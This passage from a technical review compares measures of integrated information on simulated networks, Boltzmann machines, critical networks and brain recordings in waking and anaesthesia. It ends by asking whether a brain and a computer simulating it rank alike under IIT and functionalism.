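The 2019 article provides evidence about finding the weakest cut, but it uses only ΦG, so it can't show whether two formulas agree. A network of 20 nodes has 524,287 two-way splits and one of 30 has more than 536 million, so researchers have to guess at the weakest cut in large networks. Toker and Sommer used spectral clustering, which sorts the nodes into two roughly equal groups according to the correlations in their activity. In 95 of 100 simulated networks with 14 or 16 nodes, this method found the same cut as an exhaustive search.

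The search method also affects which cut is found. A rival algorithm, designed for searches without normalisation, found the right cut in only 3 of the 100 networks. Although Toker and Sommer had set it to minimise the normalised loss, it cut off a single node in 49 networks, compared with one for the exhaustive search. They repeated the comparison on recordings from the cortex of two awake macaques, using 224 overlapping sets of 14 electrodes. The rival algorithm isolated one electrode in 145 sets, and the exhaustive search did so in 39.

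For the whole left cortex of one monkey, a third method found two cuts with the same normalised loss, slightly lower than the loss from spectral clustering. The two cuts had almost nothing in common. Their Rand index, the share of electrode pairs that are together in both cuts or apart in both, was 0.5, which is close to the minimum for two-way splits of that many electrodes. Because the cuts tie, a small change in the recording could switch which one is selected. The reported ΦG would then jump if the two cuts have different divisors, but would hardly change if both split the cortex into similar halves.

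Toker and Sommer also used their method to compare 950 simulated networks of 100 nodes. The networks had the same number of links and the same coupling, but differed in how many links ran to distant nodes instead of neighbours. ΦG rose with global efficiency, which is high when any node can reach any other in a few steps (ρ = 0.91), and fell with modularity (ρ = −0.90). The six eight-node networks showed nearly the reverse pattern. ΦG ranked the fully connected network last, although no network is more efficient, and the one-way ring first, although a signal there may need seven steps to reach its target. Toker and Sommer fixed the coupling instead of the spectral radius, allowed uneven cuts, and simulated oscillators, and any of these differences could account for the reversal.

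### Boltzmann machines

A Boltzmann machine is a network of two-state nodes that update at random, with odds that depend on their inputs. Each node is either +1 or −1. If h is the weighted sum of a node's inputs, its next state is +1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2βh)).

The parameter β multiplies every weight, so it scales the strength of all the links together. At β = 0, each node takes either state with equal probability, regardless of its inputs. As β grows, a node's state depends more on its inputs, and as β approaches infinity the network becomes deterministic.

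Kanwal, Grochow and Ay (2017), in *Comparing Information-Theoretic Measures of Complexity in Boltzmann Machines*, compared four measures as β increased in networks of five nodes. They calculated whole-minus-sum Phi, stochastic interaction and ΦG with every node as its own part. The fourth measure was multi-information, the total dependence among the nodes at a single moment. With random weights between 0 and 1, stochastic interaction and ΦG rose and then fell on average over 100 networks, as many researchers expect a measure of complexity to do. Multi-information rose throughout, and whole-minus-sum Phi became negative.

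The turning points are easiest to see with two nodes, where one can calculate exact values. In bits, with every weight equal to 1 (including each node's link to itself):

| β | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-information | 0.010 | 0.059 | 0.124 | 0.216 | 0.325 | 0.649 | 1 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.082 | 0.175 | 0.229 | 0.262 | 0.271 | 0.196 | 0 |
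| ΦG | 0.072 | 0.133 | 0.156 | 0.160 | 0.150 | 0.087 | 0 |
| Whole-minus-sum Phi | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.046 | −0.054 | −0.453 | −1 |

All four measures rise with β up to about 0.42, so they rank weakly coupled networks in the same order. Whole-minus-sum Phi then starts to fall, followed by ΦG at about 0.58 and stochastic interaction at about 0.69, while multi-information keeps rising. ΦG and stochastic interaction rank any two networks with β between 0.58 and 0.69 in opposite orders, although their curves look much alike. The two measures agree again above 0.69.

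As coupling strengthens, whole-minus-sum Phi is the first measure to start falling, because strong links make the nodes alike and the measure subtracts their shared information twice. In the strong-coupling limit, the network becomes Tegmark's pair of equal bits that never change, for which whole-minus-sum Phi is −1.

The pattern is less regular when some weights are negative and nodes can inhibit each other. In one of Kanwal and colleagues' networks, stochastic interaction kept rising as β increased, while ΦG eventually fell to zero. The two measures would therefore rank two strongly coupled versions of that network in opposite orders, however large β became. In another network, all the measures settled at values above zero. Kanwal and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in the measures, because a deterministic network can keep cycling through many states instead of staying in one.

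They do raise a problem with ΦG. In a Boltzmann machine each node has its own independent randomness, and no outside source acts on several nodes at once. But the cut model behind ΦG can still attribute part of the links' effect to shared noise, as it did for the two nodes with independent noise, so ΦG comes out too low. (Kanwal and colleagues used a variant by Amari that allows any dependence among the nodes' present states, and the table above does too.)

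Langer and Ay (2020), in *Complexity as Causal Information Integration*, conclude from this that the right measure depends on whether anything outside the system acts on several nodes. If nothing does, stochastic interaction measures the links alone and is a reasonable choice. If a known outside source does, it should be added to the model, which gives the Φ_T that later appeared in the test on racetrack agents. For an unknown source, they propose a new measure whose cut model contains a hidden common cause. This measure never exceeds Φ_T but can fall below it, because the hidden cause may account for influence that comes from real links. Recordings of the nodes alone may not reveal which case applies.

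### Networks near a critical point

Physicists call the same update rule the kinetic Ising model, which was originally a model of magnets. In its simplest form, each of N units influences every unit with strength J/N. If J is below 1 and the network is very large, the units behave almost independently. If J is above 1, they keep each other mostly up or mostly down. The network is most sensitive to small changes at the critical point, J = 1. *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (Aguilera and Di Paolo, 2018) found that integrated information grows without limit at certain critical points as such networks get larger.

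Aguilera (2019), in *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory*, showed that this result depends on choices that have little to do with the idea of integration. He adapted the φ of version 3.0 to networks of up to a few hundred units, mostly treating all the units as one mechanism. The weakest cut always isolates a single unit, because all the units are alike. Even with the cut settled, one must decide how to carry it out:

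| Choice | Option | Where φ is highest |
|---|---|---|
| When the cut injects noise | At the first step only | Above the critical point |
| | At every step | Near the critical point |
| How likely each past state was | All equally likely | Far above the critical point |
| | As likely as in normal activity | Near the critical point |
| What units outside the mechanism do | Carry on as normal | Near the critical point |
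| | Act as random noise | At a higher J |
| | Stay frozen | Above the critical point |

For the first choice, Aguilera followed the network over several time steps. If the cut injects noise only once, its effect fades, and φ is zero at the critical point, J = 1. If it injects noise at every step, the effects accumulate. The two kinds of cut would therefore rank a network at J = 1 and one slightly above it in opposite orders. IIT 3.0 uses only one step, so the two options are identical there, and it treats all past states as equally likely.

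The last three rows concern a mechanism made up of three quarters of the units. If the remaining quarter is noise that averages to zero, all the feedback comes from the mechanism, so the peak should move to where ¾J = 1, or J ≈ 1.33. Version 3.0 treats units outside a mechanism as noise if they belong to the candidate system and as frozen if they don't, so the peak doesn't fall at the intact network's critical point under either rule.

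Aguilera also compared two distances between the intact and the cut network. Both peak near the critical point, but as the network grows, the peak rises under the earth mover's distance and shrinks under the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Isolating one unit out of N shifts the average state of every other unit by an amount proportional to 1/N. The earth mover's distance adds up N such shifts, so the total doesn't shrink as N grows. The divergence depends on the square of each shift, so its total is proportional to 1/N. At the critical point, the earth mover's distance therefore ranks a network of 256 units above one of 64, and the divergence reverses that order. The choice of distance matters much less for networks of equal size and different J.

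Network size can reverse the order of two systems even when the distance measure stays the same. Aguilera connected a region A, whose units influence each other, to a region E, whose units don't. With strong links between the regions, A alone had more integrated information than A and E together in networks of 8 and 16 units, but less in networks of 64 and 128. He warns that calculations on small, simplified models of a brain may therefore identify the wrong part as the most integrated.

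All of this assumes that a good measure should single out the critical point. Aguilera defends this assumption because the network is most sensitive there, but he concedes that IIT is about causes, not activity, so critical dynamics don't imply maximal integration. *The Emergence of Integrated Information, Complexity, and ‘Consciousness’ at Criticality* calculated Φ for 159 random five-node networks with positive weights and found that the variance of Φ, rather than Φ itself, peaked at the critical point. *Information dynamics of in silico EEG Brain Waves* (2023) found that integrated information in a simulated neural population peaked at two transitions between kinds of activity, one of which had no exact critical point.

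A recent revision of the theory adds another way for coupling to change the order. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* defines a system's integrated information as the lowest of four quantities, instead of the loss across its weakest cut: the loss on the side of causes, the loss on the side of effects, specification (how far the system raises the probability of a particular state) and differentiation (whether that state is one of several real alternatives). *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) points out that the result can fall to zero when a network becomes fully deterministic, even though every cut still causes a loss. Presumably this is because of differentiation, since a deterministic network has only one possible next state. Reducing the noise could then move a network up a ranking based on losses but down one based on the revised φₛ.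 If the revised φₛ is zero for all deterministic networks, all 2,032 networks in Nilsen and colleagues' test would score zero and could not be ranked.

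## Brain recordings in waking, sleep and anaesthesia

A person's behaviour gives some evidence of which brain state should rank higher, whereas for two simulated networks there is no evidence outside the measures. A waking person answers questions and follows instructions, while a deeply anaesthetised person does neither. These signs are fallible, since an unresponsive person can be dreaming, but they don't depend on any measure of integrated information. We can therefore ask whether two measures rank waking and anaesthesia in the same order, and whether that order is the expected one.

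To find out whether rival measures rank waking, sleep and anaesthesia in the same order, researchers have to calculate them from the same recordings, and few have done so. Most studies use only one measure, which can test that measure but not whether it agrees with another. Even if two studies each find that its measure falls under anaesthesia, the measures may not agree, because the studies also differ in drugs, recording method and analysis.

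### Studies that used one measure

Kim, Hudetz and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography*, analysed the EEG of 19 healthy volunteers. Ten received ketamine, and nine received propofol followed by isoflurane. The researchers drew 600 random sets of eight electrodes, found the two-way split of each set that lost the least information, and averaged the results. They then subtracted the value that shuffled recordings gave. Their printed formula is that of stochastic interaction, with uncertainty estimated from the errors of a linear prediction.

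With both sets of drugs, the measure fell in the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles per second) but rose in the slower delta and theta bands and in the faster gamma band. The same formula applied to the same recording can therefore rank waking above or below anaesthesia, depending on which frequency band is analysed. Under deep isoflurane, the EEG alternates between bursts of activity and near silence. The measure was about as high as in waking or higher during the bursts, and close to zero in every band during the silences. In the alpha band, the measure stayed below its waking level after the volunteers had recovered.

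Kim and colleagues conclude that their measure alone can't distinguish all these states. The choice of formula may be partly responsible, because stochastic interaction includes information the parts share at a single moment, and anaesthetics often produce slow waves that reach many electrodes at once. Whole-minus-sum Phi or Φ* might have ordered the delta band differently, but Kim and colleagues did not calculate either.

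The work on fruit flies comes closer to IIT's own Φ. In *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal*, Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021) used recordings from 15 sites across the brains of 13 flies, awake and under isoflurane. They reduced each signal to two states, above or below its median voltage, and applied the IIT 3.0 calculation to every set of four sites. Φ fell under anaesthesia in 12 of the 13 flies. This measure only approximates the Φ that the theory defines, because the researchers estimated the transition table from ordinary activity instead of putting the brain into each possible state.

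Leung and colleagues also compared Φ with the 15 values of φ for each set of four sites, one per subset. Together these values distinguished waking from anaesthesia more accurately than Φ did. But they are an intermediate step in calculating Φ, so the fall in both under anaesthesia does not show that rival measures agree.

Sleep has received less attention. The study of local circuits in non-REM sleep found that time-averaged Φ collapsed, and in earlier recordings from macaque cortex, integrated information fell during both sleep and anaesthesia. Neither result shows that rival measures rank waking and sleep in the same order.

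*A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2024) reports functional MRI (fMRI) scans of 15 volunteers before, during and after propofol anaesthesia, and of 22 patients with lasting disorders of consciousness after brain injury. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. The study focused on a "workspace" of regions that combine information from many parts of the brain. Integration within this workspace was lower under propofol and in the patients, and it rose again when the volunteers recovered. This too is evidence about one notion of integration, but the framework behind the study also offers an explanation of why the measures disagree.

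### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Luppi and colleagues introduce the framework with the example of two eyes. A person can still see much of a scene with either eye closed, so that information is redundant. Some of the scene is visible to only one eye, so that information is unique to that eye. Depth information that comes from comparing the two images requires both eyes, so it is synergistic.

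Integrated information decomposition applies this division to the past and the present of a system at once. The newest published version is in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025). With two nodes, A and B, information in the past can be redundant (R), unique to A (Uᴬ), unique to B (Uᴮ) or synergistic (S), and so can information in the present. The resulting 4 × 4 = 16 components add up to the time-delayed mutual information. For example, Uᴬ→Uᴮ is information that only A carried one step ago and only B carries now, so it has moved from A to B. R→R is information that both nodes carried and both still carry.

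What A's past reveals about A's present includes everything that A carried and still carries, whether or not B carries it too:

I(A₀;A₁) = R→R + R→Uᴬ + Uᴬ→R + Uᴬ→Uᴬ

The formula for B has Uᴮ in place of Uᴬ. Whole-minus-sum Phi takes the total of all 16 components and subtracts both of these sums. The total contains R→R once, but each of the two sums contains it as well, so the subtraction leaves it with a minus sign:

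whole-minus-sum Phi = (the seven components that involve S) + Uᴬ→Uᴮ + Uᴮ→Uᴬ − R→R

The revised Phi, ΦR, adds the redundancy back:

ΦR = whole-minus-sum Phi + R→R

What remains is synergy and transfer.

Calculating ΦR requires a value for R→R, which ordinary information theory doesn't provide. Even with a definition of redundancy for a single target, there are only 15 equations for the 16 components. Mediano and colleagues set R→R to the smallest of four quantities: the information A's past gives about A's present, A's past about B's present, B's past about A's present, and B's past about B's present.

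Adding R→R back can reverse the order of two systems. In system P, a coin flip sets node A at each step, and node B copies A's previous value but makes an error a quarter of the time. In system Q, each node holds two bits. The first bit is the same in both nodes and never changes. The second works as in P, except that B copies it without error.

| In bits | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Time-delayed mutual information | 0.19 | 2 |
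| A's information about its own past | 0 | 1 |
| B's information about its own past | 0 | 1 |
| Whole-minus-sum Phi | 0.19 | 0 |
| R→R | 0 | 1 |
| ΦR | 0.19 | 1 |

Whole-minus-sum Phi ranks P above Q, and ΦR reverses the order. Node A sends node B one bit in Q and only 0.19 bits in P, but whole-minus-sum Phi ranks Q lower because it subtracts the unchanging bit that Q's nodes share.

The correction changes the order in only some cases. In the two-node model with shared noise, ΦR is 0.298 nats when the noises are independent and 0.154 nats when their correlation is 0.5. Whole-minus-sum Phi also falls, so the two measures rank these systems in the same order. But in the two-node Boltzmann machine, raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers whole-minus-sum Phi and raises ΦR from 0.323 to 0.365 bits.

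### How much of the disagreement this explains

One can test each measure on imaginary systems that contain only one of the 16 components. Mediano and colleagues did this for four measures, and the table adds ΦR:

| The only component | Whole-minus-sum Phi | ΦR | ψ | ΦG | Causal density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy that stays synergy | + | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Synergy that becomes unique or redundant | + | + | + | + | + |
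| Unique or redundant information that becomes synergy | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer from one node to the other | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Unique information that becomes redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Redundancy that stays redundancy | − | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This fully accounts for the copying, comparing and parity systems, because each contains a single component. ψ doesn't respond to transfer, which is all the copying system has, and causal density doesn't respond to synergy that stays synergy, which is all the parity system has.

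The decomposition can also explain why measures appear to agree. Across 1,053 sets of time series, Mediano and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 between how much information a variable stores and how much it transfers to another. Both quantities include the component Uᴬ→R, in which one node's information becomes common to both nodes. When the researchers removed its influence, the average correlation fell to almost exactly zero.

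The table is much less useful for predicting how two networks will rank. ΦG and causal density have the same entries in every row, yet ΦG ranked the six eight-node networks in the same order as ψ and in a different order from causal density. Shared noise also raised ΦG and lowered causal density in the random networks. The signs in the table show which components affect a measure but not how strongly, and real networks mix many components. ΦG is also calculated by searching for the best-fitting model, not by adding up components.

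Stochastic interaction, which differed from the other measures most often, is missing from the table. The 16 components divide only the information that passes from past to present, so they exclude what a system's parts share at a single moment. Φ* is also missing. The decomposition therefore leaves several of the reversals found in simulations unexplained, although it does show that some of the measures capture different things.

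### The dispute over redundancy

One objection to ΦR is that, like ψ, it depends on a contested definition of redundancy. Some of the properties researchers want from such a definition are incompatible. Mediano and colleagues' definition, like the one in the Gaussian formula for ψ, depends on the amount of information, not its content. Suppose each node holds two bits, and at each step it keeps one and exchanges the other with its neighbour. All four bits are independent, so the nodes never share any information. Whole-minus-sum Phi is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 bits, which matches the two bits exchanged. But each node's past gives one bit about its own present and one bit about its neighbour's. The definition counts the smallest of these four quantities, 1 bit, as redundancy, so ΦR is 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

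Under a definition that required the shared information to have the same content, R→R would be zero and ΦR would be 2. The system would then tie with a pair of one-bit nodes that exchange their values, whereas the published formula ranks the system higher.

Mediano and colleagues reply that R→R has a minus sign however redundancy is measured, so their diagnosis of whole-minus-sum Phi holds under any definition. For numerical results, they compare choosing a definition to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, where no option suits every problem and one should check whether a different one changes the conclusions. They repeated their analyses with a second definition, based on how much each observation changes the surprise at an outcome. Across the 1,053 datasets, which range from brain scans to the brightness of stars, the two versions of ΦR had a Spearman correlation of 0.95.

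If the values followed a bivariate normal distribution, this would mean that the two versions put about 90 per cent of pairs in the same order. That is strong agreement, but such varied datasets probably include many pairs that are easy to order. The calculations also used Gaussian formulas, and many definitions of redundancy coincide for Gaussian systems, so the result is weaker evidence of agreement for networks of two-state nodes. It also compares two versions of one measure rather than two rival measures.

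### Four measures on the same scans

Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison on brain data in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*. They used fMRI scans of 15 people, five macaques, four marmosets and 43 mice, with several anaesthetics. They calculated each measure for every pair of brain regions, each of which can be partitioned in only one way, and averaged over the pairs.

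Besides ΦR, they calculated whole-minus-sum Phi (which they call Φ2008), causal density and net flow. Net flow is the difference between the transfer from one region to the other and the transfer back. It is equivalent to a measure of irreversibility that often falls when people lose consciousness, though it was not designed to measure integrated information.

| Change under anaesthesia | ΦR | Whole-minus-sum Phi | Causal density | Net flow |
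|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | falls | no clear change | falls | falls |
| Macaques | falls | no clear change | no clear change | falls |
| Marmosets | falls | rises | no clear change | falls |
| Mice | falls | rises | rises | falls |

In mice, the fall in ΦR was statistically significant with the anaesthetic halothane, but not with a combination of medetomidine and isoflurane. The fall was significant in both cases when the researchers used random sets of six regions, split into two groups of three, instead of pairs. The rise in causal density was the only significant change in that measure in mice. "No clear change" means the researchers found no significant difference, which doesn't show that a measure ranks the two states equally. The clearest disagreement is therefore in marmosets and mice, where ΦR and whole-minus-sum Phi moved in opposite directions.

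In the decomposition, the two measures differ only by R→R, so if ΦR fell while whole-minus-sum Phi rose, R→R must have fallen by more than ΦR did. The waking brains had more synergy and transfer but also more redundancy, which lowered their whole-minus-sum Phi.

Mediano and colleagues found the same effect when they varied the strength of the links between brain regions in a simulation of human fMRI signals. ΦR peaked and whole-minus-sum Phi became sharply negative near the strength at which the model best matches recordings from waking people. The two measures would thus put that setting at opposite ends of the order.

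Luppi and colleagues also found that when the human volunteers recovered consciousness, ΦR and net flow rose again but causal density did not. In macaques, electrical stimulation of the central thalamus, a region deep in the brain, woke the animals while they were still receiving propofol, and ΦR rose. This is good evidence that ΦR doesn't merely track the presence of the drug. ΦR did not match behaviour perfectly, however, because low-intensity stimulation of a neighbouring part of the thalamus raised it slightly without waking the animals. High-intensity stimulation there didn't wake them either, and left ΦR unchanged.

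The researchers then tested how well the four measures predicted the macaques' arousal, scored from 0 to 11. Together the measures explained 57 per cent of the variation. ΦR accounted for about half of that, or 29 per cent of the total, and was more than twice as important as net flow, the next best predictor. When the researchers added the ordinary correlation between regions as a fifth predictor, ΦR's share of the explained variation was still 46 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the correlation.

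Time-delayed mutual information would have been a useful control here, because it ranked the six eight-node networks much as the integration measures did, but it was not among the predictors. In the marmosets, both ΦR and R→R fell, so the signals may have carried less information of most kinds from one moment to the next. The stimulation data also come from only three macaques, two of which were scanned under anaesthesia.

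### Why two states of one brain are an easy test

Comparing a brain with itself holds its size, its wiring and the recording method fixed. (The waking and anaesthetised mice were different animals, but with the same kind of brain.) In simulated networks, the measures often disagreed because they responded differently to the number and arrangement of links, so a test that keeps these constant can't show whether the measures would rank different systems alike. Two invented measures of two brains show the problem:

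| | Brain 1, awake | Brain 1, anaesthetised | Brain 2, awake | Brain 2, anaesthetised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure M | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Measure N | 4 | 3 | 9 | 7 |

Both measures rank waking above anaesthesia in each brain. But M is higher for the first brain even when it is anaesthetised and the second is awake, while N is higher for the second brain in every condition.

Waking and anaesthesia are also only one pair of states, and a measure unrelated to integration would have an even chance of ordering them correctly. Repeating the comparison in 15 people doesn't amount to 15 independent tests, because the drug changes the signal in much the same way in each person.

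Many simpler properties of the signal separate the same two states. Kim and colleagues' measure tended to rise and fall with EEG power and with the connectivity between electrodes. In the alpha band, its correlation with the number of modules in the electrode network was −0.87. In the scans of four species, anaesthesia raised the input that a model of the brain's wiring would need to move from one pattern of activity to the next. In the primates, this input was higher when ΦR was lower. Lempel-Ziv complexity also falls under many anaesthetics, though it followed the theory's Phi only loosely on small networks.

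Evidence from a single brain still has an advantage over the simulations because behaviour gives some indication of the right answer. Such evidence can count against a measure, as the marmoset results do against whole-minus-sum Phi as a guide to arousal, but it can't calibrate a measure for use on different brains.

Computer models by Luppi and colleagues show that comparing ΦR values across brains could be misleading. The researchers built models of the human, macaque and mouse brain, tuned them to recordings of waking subjects, and then strengthened inhibition in the regions where a marker gene for inhibitory cells is most active. The average ΦR was 0.0100 for the human model, 0.0083 for the macaque and 0.0043 for the mouse. This ranking of species looks plausible, but another macaque model, which included parts of the thalamus and was tuned to anaesthetised animals, had a ΦR of 0.048,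 nearly five times the human value. The researchers tested for differences only between versions of the same model, where the regions and their wiring match.

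## A brain and a computer that simulates it

Behaviour gave some indication of how waking and anaesthesia should rank, but it can't rank a brain against a computer that simulates it exactly, because both would answer questions and describe their experiences in the same way. Someone who wonders whether the computer is conscious might therefore turn to a measure of integrated information, but the measures disagree in principle. Every dynamical measure must have the same value for both systems when it is calculated on the simulated variables. IIT's own Phi depends on the physical units, so it can be far higher for the brain than for the computer.

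### Why the dynamical measures must tie

Suppose a neural system has the joint state X, and a computer stores the state of each neural unit in a register of its own. Call the joint state of the registers Y. Let f translate each unit's state into the matching register value, and count one step of Y as the time the computer takes to simulate one step of X. The simulation is exact if, for every pair of states x₀ and x₁,

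P(Y₀ = f(x₀), Y₁ = f(x₁)) = P(X₀ = x₀, X₁ = x₁).

Calculating any of the six dynamical measures requires only these probabilities and a division into parts. Entropy is −Σ p log p, so it doesn't depend on what the states are called or made of. X and its parts therefore have the same entropies and mutual informations as Y and its parts. Whole-minus-sum Phi, stochastic interaction and causal density are sums and differences of these quantities, so they match too. ψ also requires a definition of overlap, but that definition uses the same probabilities. The mistaken decoder in Φ* uses the parts' own statistics, which match, so the best β and the information lost also match. For ΦG, each cut model of the brain has a counterpart for the registers with the same Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the minimum is the same. Every partition of X also has a counterpart in Y with the same loss, so searching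 for the weakest cut gives the same value.

The tie is exact, and longer recordings would not break it. Recordings from inside the system don't help either, because the computer's registers reproduce the brain's internal states as well as its output. Such recordings did distinguish He and colleagues' recurrent network from its feed-forward counterpart.

A brain and an exact simulation of it still score the same under perturbation if one perturbs only the simulated variables. Clinicians use the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how varied the EEG response to a magnetic pulse is. An exact simulation that included the pulse and the electrodes would have the same PCI as the brain. One could also set the computer's registers to each possible state, record what follows and obtain the simulated system's transition table. Applying IIT's formula to that table would give the simulated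 system's Φ. The theory's proponents reject this calculation because the registers are not the computer's only physical units and do not act on each other directly.

### The four-unit target and the 117-unit computer

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, suspected that a computer simulating a brain would break into many small complexes, each with a low Φ, rather than form one large complex, because the elements of digital circuits have few inputs and outputs. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, analyzed a case small enough to calculate.

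*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes a target system of four two-state units, P, Q, R and S, and a computer that simulates it. The computer has 117 units, arranged like a conventional stored-program machine. Four data registers hold the simulated state, and the program holds the target's transition table. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs, uses the current state to look up the next one. Buffers keep the result until a clock lets the registers change. After eight updates, the registers hold the target's next state.

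| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| φₛ of the whole | above 0 | 0 |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | 391.25 | at most 6 in each complex |

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives this value for the target's Φ in ibits, IIT's unit of intrinsic information. Four units can reach such a high value because version 4.0 also counts overlaps between the causes and effects of different subsets. Four units have 15 non-empty subsets, and there are 32,767 ways to choose one or more of them.

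The whole computer has a φₛ of zero, so at least one cut through it loses nothing. A clock that sends signals to the other units but receives none would be enough to cause this. IIT does not add up the Φ of separate fragments, but even if it did, the 24 fragments would total at most 144, which is less than the target's Φ.

Findlay and colleagues also reprogrammed the computer to simulate a second target, four units that follow the cellular automaton Rule 110. This target has a very different cause-effect structure from the first, but the computer's fragments remained small and simple. Marshall and colleagues argue that a larger computer of this design could simulate any system and would still fragment, because its signals must pass through the same kind of bottleneck.

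Marshall and colleagues report that grouping the computer's logic gates into larger units doesn't reproduce the target's structure either. Larger units matter because IIT looks for the grain with the highest φₛ, and logic gates may be too fine a grain, as atoms would be for describing a brain. The result depends partly on IIT's rule that each larger unit must be integrated in its own right. The natural grouping would have one large unit for each of the four simulated units, but all four large units would need the multiplexer, and presumably they can't share it. A critic who rejected the rule could rank the systems in a different order.

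The order may also depend on the version of the theory. The target and the computer are both deterministic and repeat the same sequence of states indefinitely. If the revised φₛ in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* is zero for every deterministic network, the target has no complex and ties with the computer at zero. Marshall and colleagues plan to add randomness to both systems in future tests.

### Recording the hardware

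The dynamical measures rank the brain and its simulation equally only if one records the simulated variables at the right moments. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, list three choices that affect the result under IIT: how to divide the system into units, how long a time step to use, and what counts as a unit's state. These choices also affect the dynamical measures.

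An invented target with two nodes shows how much. The nodes swap states at every step, and all four joint states are equally common. A computer simulates them with two registers and, like the 117-unit machine, takes eight updates per step. The registers change only on the last of these. One can calculate the values exactly:

| In bits | Whole-minus-sum Phi | Stochastic interaction | Causal density |
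|---|---|---|---|
| Target, every step | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Registers, every eighth update | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Registers, every update | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Registers and backup copies, every eighth update | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Registers that store a code, every eighth update | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

From one update to the next, each register usually keeps its value, so its past predicts its present well and the swap contributes little to whole-minus-sum Phi. This is enough to reverse a ranking. A second pair of nodes that also swap states, but in which each miscopies the other a tenth of the time, has a whole-minus-sum Phi of 1.06 bits. The simulation ranks above this pair if one reads the registers at every eighth update, and below it if one reads them at every update.

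In the fourth row, the computer runs the same simulation with a backup copy of each register. One can now divide the four units so that each half holds both values. Each half's present state is then enough to predict its future, so stochastic interaction, ψ, Φ* and ΦG are all zero across this cut. Whole-minus-sum Phi falls to −2 because both halves carry the same two bits.

In the last row, the first register stores the state of node A, and the second stores whether A and B differ. The joint states still follow one another exactly as in the target, but no register corresponds to node B. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) makes the same point about IIT, that two systems whose overall states follow the same transitions can still differ in integrated information. Deriving the tie therefore requires a register for each unit, as well as a correct simulation of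 the whole.

Decoding the registers first and applying the measure to A and B would restore the tie, but researchers would then have to specify which codes are allowed. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) recall the old worry that a clever enough relabelling can match almost any physical system to almost any program. A researcher who could use any code might likewise find high integrated information in almost anything.

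Brains and computers share no natural unit or time step. A neuron's activity changes over milliseconds, in which time a fast processor makes millions of updates. Ranking the two with a dynamical measure therefore requires choosing which variables to compare, and choosing the simulated ones guarantees a tie regardless of any recordings.

### What follows from equal function

IIT's proponents accept the order the theory gives. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch argue that simulating a brain doesn't make a computer conscious, just as simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) draws the same contrast between doing and being. The best argument for this view is that a register stands for a neuron only because a programmer assigned it that role, whereas an experience exists for its subject whether or not anyone interprets anything.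 If so, experience should depend on what the physical parts do to each other, not on what they represent.

The star example doesn't show that a simulation always lacks the property it simulates, since a simulated calculator really does add. The dispute is over whether experience is more like gravity or more like addition. Kanai and Ma conclude that calling something a simulation doesn't show that it lacks experience. To show that, a critic must identify a structure that matters for consciousness and that the computer lacks.

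Findlay and colleagues identify a difference between the brain and the computer in what IIT calls cause-effect structure, so the disagreement becomes whether experience depends on that structure. Marshall and colleagues suggest that evolution has made function and cause-effect structure go together in humans, and that this is why experience accompanies intelligent behaviour in us. But if the two always go together in the people we can test, it will be hard to show by experiment which of them experience depends on.

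Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on what it does, so the same function is a reason to expect the same experience. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, criticises IIT for denying this about a brain and its digital simulation. In a well-known argument for functionalism, devices that do the same job replace someone's neurons one at a time. The person would still say that nothing had changed, and would still believe it to the extent that beliefs depend on function. If their experience had faded, they would be wrong about it, and no fault in their reasoning or memory would explain the mistake.

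IIT's proponents can accept much of this. *The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) reports that Tononi and Koch claim an electronic device with connections and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious. Replacing neurons with separate devices keeps the wiring, so it need not lower Φ. Φ would fall only when the devices' work was moved onto shared hardware. But a functionalist can imagine that move happening gradually too. The person's reports would again stay the same while Φ collapsed, so IIT's proponents have to accept that sincere reports of experience can be false.

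Functionalists have to say in how much detail two systems' functions must match. Kanai and Ma earlier defined a system's functional state by its output after every possible sequence of future inputs. Under that definition, a gigantic lookup table is equivalent to a brain if it lists the right response to every history. They now think the definition leaves out something important, and they also require the systems' internal mechanisms to respond to interventions in the same way.

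It is unclear whether the 117-unit computer would pass. If one changes a data register, the later simulated states change just as the target's would. But the computer contains no link from P to Q, so to imitate cutting that link, one would have to rewrite entries in the stored table. Whether the computer passes depends on which interventions count, and Kanai and Ma leave this to the theory of consciousness one starts from. They do not claim that every simulation is conscious or that any existing computer has the required organisation. A functionalist could therefore rank the computer below the target without accepting IIT.

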